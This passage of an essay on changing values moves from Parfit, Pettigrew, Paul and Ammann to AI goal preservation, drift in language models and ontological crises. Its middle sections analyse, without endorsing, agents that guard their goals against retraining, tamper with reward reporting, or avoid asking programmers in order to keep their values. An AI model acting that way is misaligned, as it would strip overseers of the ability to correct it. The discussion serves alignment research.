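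Pettigrew also defends giving some weight to past preferences. Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became devoted to physics. Now she has offers to join a band and to study physics at university. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that Blandine has her university place only because her earlier selves made sacrifices. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours and put aside her own interests for the family's education. If Roshni can reasonably consider her grandmother's wish that she go to university, Blandine can reasonably consider what her earlier selves wanted.

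These are reasons for favouring some weights over others, but Pettigrew accepts that they don't add up to a rule. Susanne Burri, in her 2022 *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore offers little practical guidance. Her example is a pension scheme that will give a tenth of Fernando's pension to charity if he signs up now. He can't reverse the decision, and he knows that by retirement he will want to keep the money. He is much like the Russian, except that nobody has promised him anything. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his retired self's values are so far from his present ones. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on quirky portraits but knows that by retirement she will want to give it away. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits.

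Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's older self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this, as it does almost any choice of weights. But then Fernanda needs to know which values are better before she can set the weights, and she wanted the method to help her with that.

### Values one cannot yet imagine

The emigrant example assumed the 9, but the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people facing such decisions can know a number like that. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. His followers, all vampires themselves, urge you to accept, but you can't learn from their enthusiasm what being a vampire would be like for you.

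Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2015) applies the same point to real choices, such as whether to have a child. A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and may also change what they care about. In an interview with The Good Men Project, Paul says that standard decision theory works well for choosing an ice cream, because the customer can see the flavours and knows which she prefers. A prospective parent cannot know in the same way what she would be like as a parent.

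Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying parents before and after a birth, according to the John Templeton Foundation, to find out whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that no preparation could have taught them. If they do, that would support Paul's claim about knowledge, but it wouldn't settle whether people should trust the judgement of the parents they become.

Pettigrew responds by treating ignorance of one's future values as ordinary uncertainty. The emigrant could find out how people like her have fared abroad and assign probabilities to several possible ratings. Paul objects that someone who decides such a personal matter by statistics is no longer deciding from her own point of view. That may be a real loss, but it doesn't show that the statistics are wrong, and a person who ignored them would have even less information.

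Many changes also happen too gradually to require a single leap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses love as an example. Neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them transforms anyone, but a long series of such steps can. The philosopher Agnes Callard has argued that people can rationally work towards a value they don't yet fully grasp, which she calls aspiration. An aspirant acts on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect sense that something is worth caring about.

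In Ammann's example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that his friend hears something in the music that he is missing. He listens attentively for several weeks, struggles at first, and eventually loves it. His hunch gives him a reason to listen to one more record, and each record gives him a slightly better idea of what he is looking for, so he never has to compare the ratings of his earlier and later selves as if they were two strangers.

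Hunches can be wrong, however. A recruit to a violent movement may also sense that its members understand something he doesn't, work hard to share their outlook, and end up convinced that his hunch was right. Callard's account explains how Daniel could reasonably change, but it is less helpful for distinguishing him from the recruit, since each has become the judge of his own success.

### Judging by how the change came about

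Pettigrew tells of two atheists who want a priest as they are dying. Bill has always hoped to face death without religious comfort, and loses his nerve at the end. Brenda is moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, converts, and has a fatal car accident on her way home. Pettigrew thinks Brenda may call for a priest but Bill should not. He suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them. One could also say that the difference lies in how each came to want a priest, whatever one thinks of religion.

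Ammann develops this approach into a general account in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, arguing that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. She judges the process, because people's standards for judging the result may also have changed. She compares Daniel with Elsa, who comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up loving jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each of them directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and offers the test as a starting point.

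It handles ordinary persuasion fairly well. If a friend shows Anna evidence about farm animals and she becomes a vegetarian, she was free to check the evidence, hear the other side and walk away. A campaigner who hid contrary evidence, or kept at her until she was too tired to argue, would leave her with much less control. But nobody can decide to find a good argument unconvincing, so "able to stop" has to mean something like able to go on examining the argument, not able to remain unpersuaded at will. Even then, a person might freely seek out a dishonest speaker and never discover the deceit, which suggests legitimacy requires some honesty as well as freedom.

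Education is a harder case because a six-year-old doesn't choose her school, can't leave it, and comes out with values that her teachers and parents picked. On a simple reading of Ammann's test, this is worse than much advertising. Ammann says she still wants to try out her account on parenting and education. The natural repair is to ask whether schooling leaves the child better able to question what she has learned, including the school's values. That separates most schools from Elsa's cult, but it assumes that the ability to question is good for the child, which some traditional communities would dispute.

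One could try to avoid that assumption by measuring the amount of influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that affect what their users want, proposes one limit on the total change a system may cause over a period and another on the change it may cause in a single step. For education, the paper suggests that the right comparison may be with a human tutor. But a lesson that cured a pupil of a prejudice in one afternoon might break the single-step limit, while years of slow indoctrination would stay within it. The limit on total change might rule out the indoctrination, but it could also rule out years of good teaching. Telling the two apart then depends on the comparison with a tutor, and someone has to decide beforehand how much a good tutor may change a child.

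With addiction, Ammann's test gives the same verdict as Parfit does on the smoker. He may have started freely, but he can't easily stop, so his friend has good reason to side with the earlier request. Recovery is a harder case for the test. Suppose an addict enters a clinic on the understanding that the staff won't let him leave for a month. Halfway through, he can no longer halt the process, yet few people would call his recovery illegitimate. His earlier consent may be enough to make it legitimate, but Elsa may have joined her cult voluntarily too, and the Russian certainly consented to the promise that later frustrated him.

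Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes. For example, she would refuse to press a button that made everyone peaceful, unless it somehow left people able to reconsider. She thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse. This seems a reasonable policy for someone who doesn't trust whoever holds the button, but it means we can't tell whether a change is good just from whether it is legitimate.

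Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perhaps ignore a change in someone's answers if it came from fatigue, and follow it if the later answers were better considered. That advice is hard to apply because it requires knowing why each person's answers changed, and the choices in their kidney study didn't reveal that.

### From one life to many generations

Parfit compares successive selves to successive generations. He notes that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children, or that our children are responsible for everything we do. If people are free to discard their parents' values, it might seem that later generations should judge for themselves.

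But the Russian's wife knew both men and could ask the older one what had changed his mind, which nobody can do over several centuries. When one generation has died before another is born, the earlier people cannot hear the arguments that persuaded the later ones, who can only guess how their predecessors would have responded. The later generation might try to work out what the dead would have valued after further reflection, or consult a stored mind from the period if they could tell that it hadn't drifted, but either would be a poor substitute for a conversation.

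Pettigrew's weights are also harder to justify here. No memories or intentions connect a woman to people born five hundred years after her, so only similar values could make them close to her. If she ignored distance and gave the present generation and the next ninety-nine equal weight, her own generation would get 1% of the total. The other 99% would go to people whose values do not exist yet and will depend partly on what she does.

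That recreates the activist's problem on a much larger scale, because the simplest way to satisfy future people may be to make them easy to satisfy. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better…?*, which looks beyond preventing extinction, suggests that with enough technology, people could choose the preferences of their biological offspring as well as those of AI systems. A generation with that power could leave its descendants a miserable world and make them love it.

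The argument from sacrifice applies best here, since Pettigrew took it from the relationship between Roshni and her grandmother. By this reasoning, people in Marin who benefit from Mrs Buck's fortune owe some consideration to her wish to keep it there. Pettigrew admits that the principle needs an exchange rate between sacrifices and obligations. Without one, it doesn't determine how much her wish should count against the needs of people in the next county.

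The problem for Ammann's account is that no generation directs the formation of its own first values. If self-determination had to begin at birth, no upbringing in history would have allowed it. But earlier people can leave their successors able to revise the values they inherit. On this view, people can wrong later generations by preventing change as well as by causing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used AI systems trained on the values of one period could prevent change by repeatedly pulling their users back towards those values.

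Even a generation that sincerely wants to leave its successors free has to guess what they will need. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill rejects premature lock-in and wants to promote open-minded, exploratory values. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) argues that this is not enough if he shows little interest in people who seriously disagree with him about ends and means, and adds that people who feel unseen tend to become indignant. A later generation that cared more about holiness or social harmony than about open-mindedness might well resent an inheritance designed to keep its options open.

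## Why would an agent protect its present goals, and when does it fail to?

Parfit's young Russian could restrain his older self only through a legal document and his wife's promise. An AI system that can rewrite its own software could restrain its later versions more directly, by making sure they keep its current goals.

### Omohundro's book lover

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect its goals unless its designers acted to prevent this. The transcript of his March 2008 conference presentation of the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the argument in short steps.

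When a system takes whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best, those actions will include changing its own software once it is capable enough. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would do harm for just as long, judged by the goal it has now. The system should therefore study its own workings before it changes anything, and find out exactly what its goal is, since its designers may have buried that in a complicated program.

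Omohundro then argues that the system would come to state its goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being better off by her own standards. A system that examined itself would look for flaws like this and remove those that were worth the effort. In the limit, it would act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

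Suppose the system loves books, and an arsonist offers to change its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. It would be content after the change, but it has to decide beforehand using its current utility function, under which a future where a powerful machine burns books is terrible. So it will refuse, and will guard its utility function against anyone who might change it without asking.

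Like the young Russian, the book lover judges by its present values. A machine that began by wanting to burn books would have the same reason to keep that goal. The argument also assumes that the machine cares about what happens to books. If it cared only about its own satisfaction, it might welcome the arsonist's offer, since burning books is easier than collecting them.

### Three ways to value the future

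Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies that value by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step it has to wait, so later steps count for less. The largest total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

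What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of a plan:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) would always stay in charge.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that its later actions will come from whatever policy it has by then.

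Suppose collecting books earns 0.6 a step and γ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10. The book lover can keep its goal or switch to a utility function that gives every outcome a 1. If it switches, it will stop collecting after the current step, because it will no longer care what happens.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
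| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always 1 is an optimal plan, since no plan can score higher. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two plans with the same actions in the world, even if they change the agent in different ways. It may therefore ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

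The proof of the last theorem works by contradiction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and then adopts a policy that would choose badly, by the original standard, in some situation it might meet. A realistic agent takes into account what the new policy would do, so adopting it must score lower than keeping the old one and was therefore not optimal. The same reasoning applies to each later change. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

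Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function. The theorem is still useful because it shows that intelligence alone doesn't produce Omohundro's result. Even an extremely intelligent hedonistic agent would deliberately abandon its goal.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The model assumes that the agent knows exactly how each of its actions will change it. An agent that doesn't know this can damage itself as the ignorant agent does, even if it calculates everything else correctly.

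The theorem also assumes that only the agent can change its utility function. In practice, an arsonist might break in and change it, or engineers might retrain the system to correct an earlier mistake. A realistic agent has reason to resist both, since either would leave it serving its current goal less well. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to accept correction, and the theorem implies that a realistic agent with a badly chosen goal won't have it by default.

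The agent's information also has to be accurate. A realistic agent that plays chess for a reward won't rewrite its utility function to count every game as a win, but the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the program that reports who won. The agent would then stop playing chess even though its utility function hadn't changed.

The model's utility functions score only what happens in the world, not which utility function the agent has. Omohundro describes an odd exception, a machine whose goal is to have the value zero stored where its utility function should be. The machine best achieves this goal by erasing its utility function. In a more ordinary exception, an agent whose utility function takes up a lot of memory may delete the parts it never expects to use. This could be a problem for precise preservation, since a goal detailed enough to cover nearly every case will contain many clauses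 that seem useless until an unusual case arises.

Finally, the terms of the goal must still mean something when the agent's model of the world changes. In an ontological crisis, an agent may have kept its utility function unchanged but no longer know what the function refers to.

### Small errors now and large ones later

The theorem also requires the agent to choose the very best plan every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that only come close. Their imperfect optimiser can choose any plan whose total value, as seen at the start, is within a small margin ε of the best. But discounting makes distant losses look small. A loss at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) of its size at the start, so a loss that looks no bigger than ε can be far larger when it arrives. In the worst case, the expected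 loss from step *t* onwards is about

min(ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.99, the most an agent can achieve is 100. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows from about 0.03 after 100 steps to 1.5 after 500 and the full 100 after about 920. The book lover could appoint a successor that collects faithfully for 900 steps and then loses interest, and this would barely change the value it calculates. An agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within the same margin at every step would never lose more than 0.01.

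If the designers cared as little about the distant future as the discount factor implies, the late losses wouldn't bother them. But they may have included the factor only because long-term planning takes too much computation, in which case the losses would matter to them.

The harm from limited knowledge doesn't compound in this way. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With the same discount factor, it can lose at most 2 of the 100, however long it runs. It never chooses badly by its own slightly mistaken standard, so it protects the mistaken goal just as a realistic agent would protect the right one. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits on the loss for agents with inaccurate beliefs and for agents that discount the future too heavily.

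An agent's losses can be very large even if they don't grow. If its predictions are wrong by up to one percentage point at each step, the upper limit on its losses is 99.5 out of a possible 100, which guarantees very little. Such an agent might do badly from the first day, though its ability to modify itself wouldn't make things worse.

These are all worst cases. Most imperfect agents might do much better, and the model leaves out people who could notice a problem and correct it. The model also doesn't show whether an agent that understood its own fallibility would be more reluctant to change itself.

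### A million changes and then a billion

A simpler argument doesn't depend on discounting. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine that changes itself a billion times without proving the changes correct is effectively certain to go wrong, because each change adds another chance of failure.

Suppose that each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, independently of the others, and that a corrupted goal never recovers. The chance that the goal survives *n* changes is

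(1 − 0.000001)^*n* ≈ e^(−*n*/1,000,000)

After a million changes, this is about 37%. After a billion, it is e^(−1000), a decimal with more than 430 zeros before its first nonzero digit. A 99% chance of surviving a billion changes would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change.

Proof helps because the changes no longer carry independent risks. If the machine makes only changes it has correctly proved safe, the main risk is a flaw in the proof method or in the definition of "safe", and every change shares that one risk. If it were 10%, the goal would have a 90% chance of surviving, whether the machine changed itself a thousand times or a billion times. Yudkowsky claimed only that proof gives a machine some chance of success if its designers get everything else right.

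Tomasik doubts that machines can supply the proofs. He thinks AGI will most plausibly come from learned systems that even their makers struggle to interpret, and a machine would also have to verify a successor more intelligent than itself. Rivals might force it to upgrade before it had finished checking. These are reasons to expect machines to change themselves without proof, though a machine might also respond to the danger by making fewer changes to the parts that hold its goals.

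The other remedy is to keep a copy of the original goal and compare each new version with it. If the comparison misses one corruption in a thousand, the risk per change falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and the goal has a 37% chance of surviving a billion changes. If it misses only one in a million, the chance rises to 99.9%. Digital error correction can keep the copy intact, but it is much harder to compare the copy with what determines the machine's behavior.

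A missed corruption may also be hard to undo. By Omohundro's argument, a book lover that has become a book burner will protect its new goal, and it has every reason not to restore the old one from the stored copy. So something the corruption hasn't reached must compare the current goal with the copy, and it needs enough power to act on the result.

### Good reasons to accept a new goal

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by giving it up. For example, one machine might be devoted to books and another, equally strong, to paintings. A war between them would destroy 60% of everything they own and leave the rest to the winner, so each can expect only 20% of the total to go to its own goal. If both instead adopt a goal that gives equal weight to books and paintings, each can expect half to go to its original goal. The machine devoted to books should accept this bargain for the sake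 of books alone, if it can check that the other machine will change too.

Omohundro credits a similar case to Carl Shulman. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, and show the result to anyone thinking of attacking it. The threat is believable because the agent would want to carry it out. Everitt and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the agent's surroundings don't respond to its choice of utility function.

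An agent may also be unsure what its values should be. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong imagines an agent that gives equal odds to two theories, that baking cakes is good and that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which theory is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. Suppose it judges the results of asking by its present, divided values. Half the time it would learn that baking cakes is good and bake one, which it now values at 0.5. The other half it would learn that killing is good and cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it prefers not to ask.

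The agent mistakenly judges a better-informed version of itself by its own uninformed values. If it judged each possible future by the theory that is right in that future, asking would be worth half of 1 plus half of 3, or 2, and it would ask. Hearing the answer, like discovering that the yellow box is empty, needn't change its terminal value, because it wanted to do whatever was right all along.

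Armstrong shows that this repair isn't enough. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake", but doesn't count the prediction as evidence until it hears the word. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it stays silent to avoid the answer. He therefore adds the condition that an agent shouldn't be able to predict which way its values will move. If it knows what it will hear, it should already have changed its values. The condition has to hold given any further fact the agent might learn, or it could still gain by avoiding some questions.

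He also describes a different kind of agent, which neither gains nor loses when its utility function changes and so has no reason to prevent or hurry the change. It would accept correction, but only in situations its designers had planned for.

A goal can also call for its own revision. Giang wanted to become a little more frivolous, and a machine might aim to promote whatever books thoughtful readers come to admire. If those readers turn from novels to poetry, the machine can start promoting poetry without giving up its aim. An agent can therefore keep its goal while changing almost everything it does, but it needs some way to tell thoughtful readers from readers whom an arsonist has deceived.

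### How firmly do language models hold their values?

Ordinary measurements of today's language models can show how much a model's answers change when people use it for a long time or train it further. They can't test Omohundro's prediction directly because these models, unlike Everitt's agents, don't choose their own utility functions.

Long use seems to affect how a model presents itself more reliably than what it values. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, and 17 shifted by at least 0.30 on a scale where the largest shift was 1.00. Compacting the earlier conversation, as coding tools do to save space, didn't reliably reset the models.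 The changes were mostly in their tone and how they talked about their identity.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models generally kept their usual assistant character in coding conversations but drifted from it more often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *The Assistant Axis* tracked activity inside three models, while *ContextEcho* examined far longer work sessions.

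*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied values more directly, by giving models characters with particular values and having the characters talk to one another. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's. These low figures may understate the change, because the measure compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. They also describe roles the models were playing, which may be more or less stable than the models' usual answers.

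Further training can change a model's answers much more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration at many points in training, and recorded whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate sample answers. Training on a collection of real chatbot conversations made one small Llama model's answers on immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, and nearly all of that change came within the first tenth of the training. A different collection made the same model more supportive of immigration.

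Developers usually follow this with preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this later stage rarely changes the values set earlier, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. For example, one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built a dataset whose paired answers differed in values, the models' stances moved further, by amounts that depended on the method.

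*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more training could remove a leaning that a model had already learned. The researchers trained eleven versions of a Llama model on different mixtures of the answers that most Democrats and most Republicans gave to survey questions. The models ranged from almost never siding with the Democrats to almost always doing so. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all eleven to the middle. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach the middle. With methods that included reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers, some of the models could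 not be rebalanced by any mixture.

The models need not have been defending their goals to show this persistence, although it looks a little like goal protection. The training methods use different signals, and one that rewards a model's own answers may have few alternatives to reinforce when the model nearly always gives the same answer. The studies also measure stated opinions, so a model that changes its answer on immigration may have adopted a different standard, or it may only have learned which answer its trainers want.

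Liu and colleagues also used the partisan models as teachers for smaller ones. The students picked up their teachers' leanings even when the training material contained no explicit questions of opinion. A developer could therefore pass a value from one model to the next without intending to, or even knowing it was there.

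## What happens to a value when its concepts no longer fit the world?

Even a value that passes intact from one holder to the next can stop being a clear guide, because the things its words refer to may stop occurring together. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides on extending moral categories, gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia lasted, he could be loyal to his republic, his party and his federation without ranking them. When Croatia declared independence in 1991, he had to choose between them, and nothing he had felt before determined how. Armstrong calls such preferences strong but underdefined.

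The different meanings of honour separated more slowly. An eighteenth-century nobleman could use the word for his courage, his honesty and his reputation, since people expected a gentleman to have all three. A descendant who resolves to live honourably may find that keeping a promise will make her look ridiculous, and she can't work out from her ancestor's ideal whether honesty or reputation matters more.

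### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc studied a very simple version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of the world, which lists the states the world can be in and predicts how actions lead from one to another. If a programmer defines the agent's utility function on those states and the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the new states have no utilities, and the agent can't plan until they do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that aims to keep a room at a certain temperature might define temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

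A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same thing under any model of the world. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room's temperature, and an agent that cares only about the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

His alternative is to translate the new states into old ones. He looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

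U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*), summed over the old states *o*

To find φ, De Blanc also needs a map in the other direction, and he chooses the pair that makes each model's behavior match the other's as closely as possible. Suppose the agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts what a step to the left would do, and translates the result back. The result should be nearly the same as the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. He scores each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and searches for the maps with the lowest total.

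He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map his program found and the resulting utilities for this goal. It also shows the utilities for a goal he did not try, standing in the old third cell.

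| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the answer seems right, since the agent walks to the new right end. For the other goal, the new middle cell is worth about half as much as the fourth, only because its behavior is about equally similar to that of two old cells. The old third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. Those descriptions now fit different cells, and that goal, as originally defined, doesn't determine which one to prefer.

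The same ambiguity affects de Blanc's own goal, since the old right end was also three steps from the left. He concedes that one might, at a stretch, want the agent to stop at the fourth cell, one short of the new end. His method chooses the new end because the agent sees and moves there as it did at the old one. But if the programmer had picked the old end because a fire alarm hung three steps from the left wall, the agent should go to the fourth cell. The search also started from random values and found several different solutions, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and offers it as a starting point.

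### Concepts that are sure to translate

Some concepts translate much more reliably than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that Alice can be sure of finding her concept somewhere in Bob's explanation only if the concept accounts for everything the two sets have in common and can be worked out from either set alone.

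The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Anyone can work it out from either of two widely separated portions of the gas, and once they know it, they learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. Any explanation Bob uses must contain everything the two portions share, including the temperature. If Alice needed both portions to work out her concept, Bob's explanation might not contain it, because he could explain everything they share using the state of one portion alone. The result holds approximately when a concept roughly meets the conditions.

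This gives a reason to state goals in terms of such concepts, but they don't always exist. Honour would qualify only if any part of a man's life, such as how he paid his debts or behaved in battle, were enough to show whether he had it. That may have been roughly true in some societies, but it isn't now. The theorem also assumes that both agents predict the same observations, but de Blanc's agent changed its model because the old one was wrong about the corridor.

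### When a stopped heart is not a death

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023) describes how the concept of death has changed. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and came with all the other signs of death, such as a decaying brain. Surgeons can now replace a heart and have the patient walking soon afterwards. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest the surgeons for murder. Most people now define death by the state of the brain, and they would have to revise that definition too if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

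Armstrong, who helped write the paper, calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. He and his colleagues argue that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together. A concept splinters when those features stop occurring together and its label no longer fits well. *Concept extrapolation* means trying to extend the concept to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When a splintered concept is part of a goal, the goal splinters too, and extending the goal is called *value extrapolation*.

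In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places these cases on a continuum. At one end, someone paints a car a new colour, and everyone agrees that it is still a car. De Blanc's crises, in which the whole model changes, are at the other end. Some old concepts have one clear successor, but temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient Greek element of air has no real successor in physics, even though Greek predictions about what happens to a stone thrown into a pond still hold.

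Keeping "as much of its meaning as possible" is a reasonable aim, but it requires knowing which parts of the meaning matter most. In the case of death, people cared more about whether the patient would recover than about the heartbeat, but the Yugoslav communist had no such ranking.

### When people don't know the answer either

A machine can be uncertain about what people want in two different ways. If someone tells a robot to put one block on top of another and it turns the first block upside down instead, any onlooker can correct it. In other cases, the people giving the instructions have never worked out what they want. Armstrong calls these cases *morally underdefined* and argues that asking people more questions won't be enough to resolve them.

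His favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether a president could stop a state from leaving, because the question had never come up. Abraham Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. Lincoln claimed that his war powers allowed him to prevent it. Each position was compatible with some of the precedents, and the country's survival depended on which one prevailed.

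Most of Armstrong's other examples are about the future. An AI chief executive might find that it can enrich the shareholders by destroying the company. Engineers might create a race of beings who want to be slaves. Doctors might offer to copy people's minds into computers. This would end death, but the copies would lack a year of memories or have slightly different personalities. Society would also have to decide how copies could reproduce and vote. Armstrong argues that a mistake about cases like these could be enormous, because they offer a very large good at the risk of a very large harm.

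One might try to settle such cases by asking what people would prefer in them, but this question has two readings. Armstrong's example is a rich man who says that he would save his money if he were poor. If he did become poor, he would actually spend it. (He might also say that he would ask his personal accountant for advice, but that is just a factual mistake about being poor.)

If an AI system acts on what the man says today, it may impose a plan that he later resents, much as Parfit's Russian resented his younger self's promise. If it acts on what he would want once he was poor, it has to assume how he became poor, since bankruptcy from medical bills might leave him with different preferences than a bad investment or years of drinking would. The system might also influence how he became poor, and so choose the preferences it would later satisfy. Armstrong wants a method for combining a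 person's preferences that would reach an acceptable result under either reading, and he doesn't choose between them.

He also suggests avoiding situations where people's preferences are too unclear. A future with spaceships and present-day morality is distant, but people's preferences about it are clear enough that it needn't be avoided. A future of imperfect copies might contain no human flourishing, so he thinks it could be better to avoid it than to work out whether the copies count. This is sensible when waiting does little harm. But if no one were copied, people would go on dying, so avoiding the choice already favors one side of it.

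### Several futures for the same past

The main difficulty is that several extensions of a value can agree about every past case but disagree about the next one, so past cases can't show which extension is correct.

Armstrong illustrates this with images that contain two handwritten digits, one above the other. Each training image has either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two possible rules, reading the top digit or the bottom one. But each curve and stroke also matches the label perfectly, so hundreds of rules fit. If the system then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can learn that the top and bottom digits vary separately and that it needs to distinguish them, but it still can't tell which digit the label referred to.

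Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, raised a harder version of the problem. Filan wants his bank balance to be high. But everything he has ever done also fits the hypothesis that he wants it to be high until the blockchain (the public record of Bitcoin transactions) reaches a certain length, and low afterwards. The blockchain grows nearly every day, so new circumstances of this kind arise constantly. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", an invented colour that fits all the green things seen so far but will apply to blue things later.

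Armstrong replies that such a reversal should leave some trace in what Filan says or does, that people would reject it if asked, and that no other human value behaves like that. He also suggests averaging over the possible extensions, so that strange ones cancel out. If Filan's wish for money has a strength of 1 today, one strange hypothesis might put it at 0 tomorrow and another at 2, which average to 1. But Filan points out that averaging "the same as today" with "the exact opposite" gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so he would stop caring about money. To get back to 1, one would have to add a hypothesis in which his wish is three times as strong, with the same weight as the reversal. The average depends on the choice of hypotheses and their weights, which Filan's past behaviour can't determine.

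Armstrong accepts that this is much like the ordinary problem of induction, which doesn't stop anyone from expecting the sun to rise. That seems a good answer to Filan's example, where every sane person would choose the same extension. But it doesn't help the Yugoslav communist, whose three possible extensions were all sensible.

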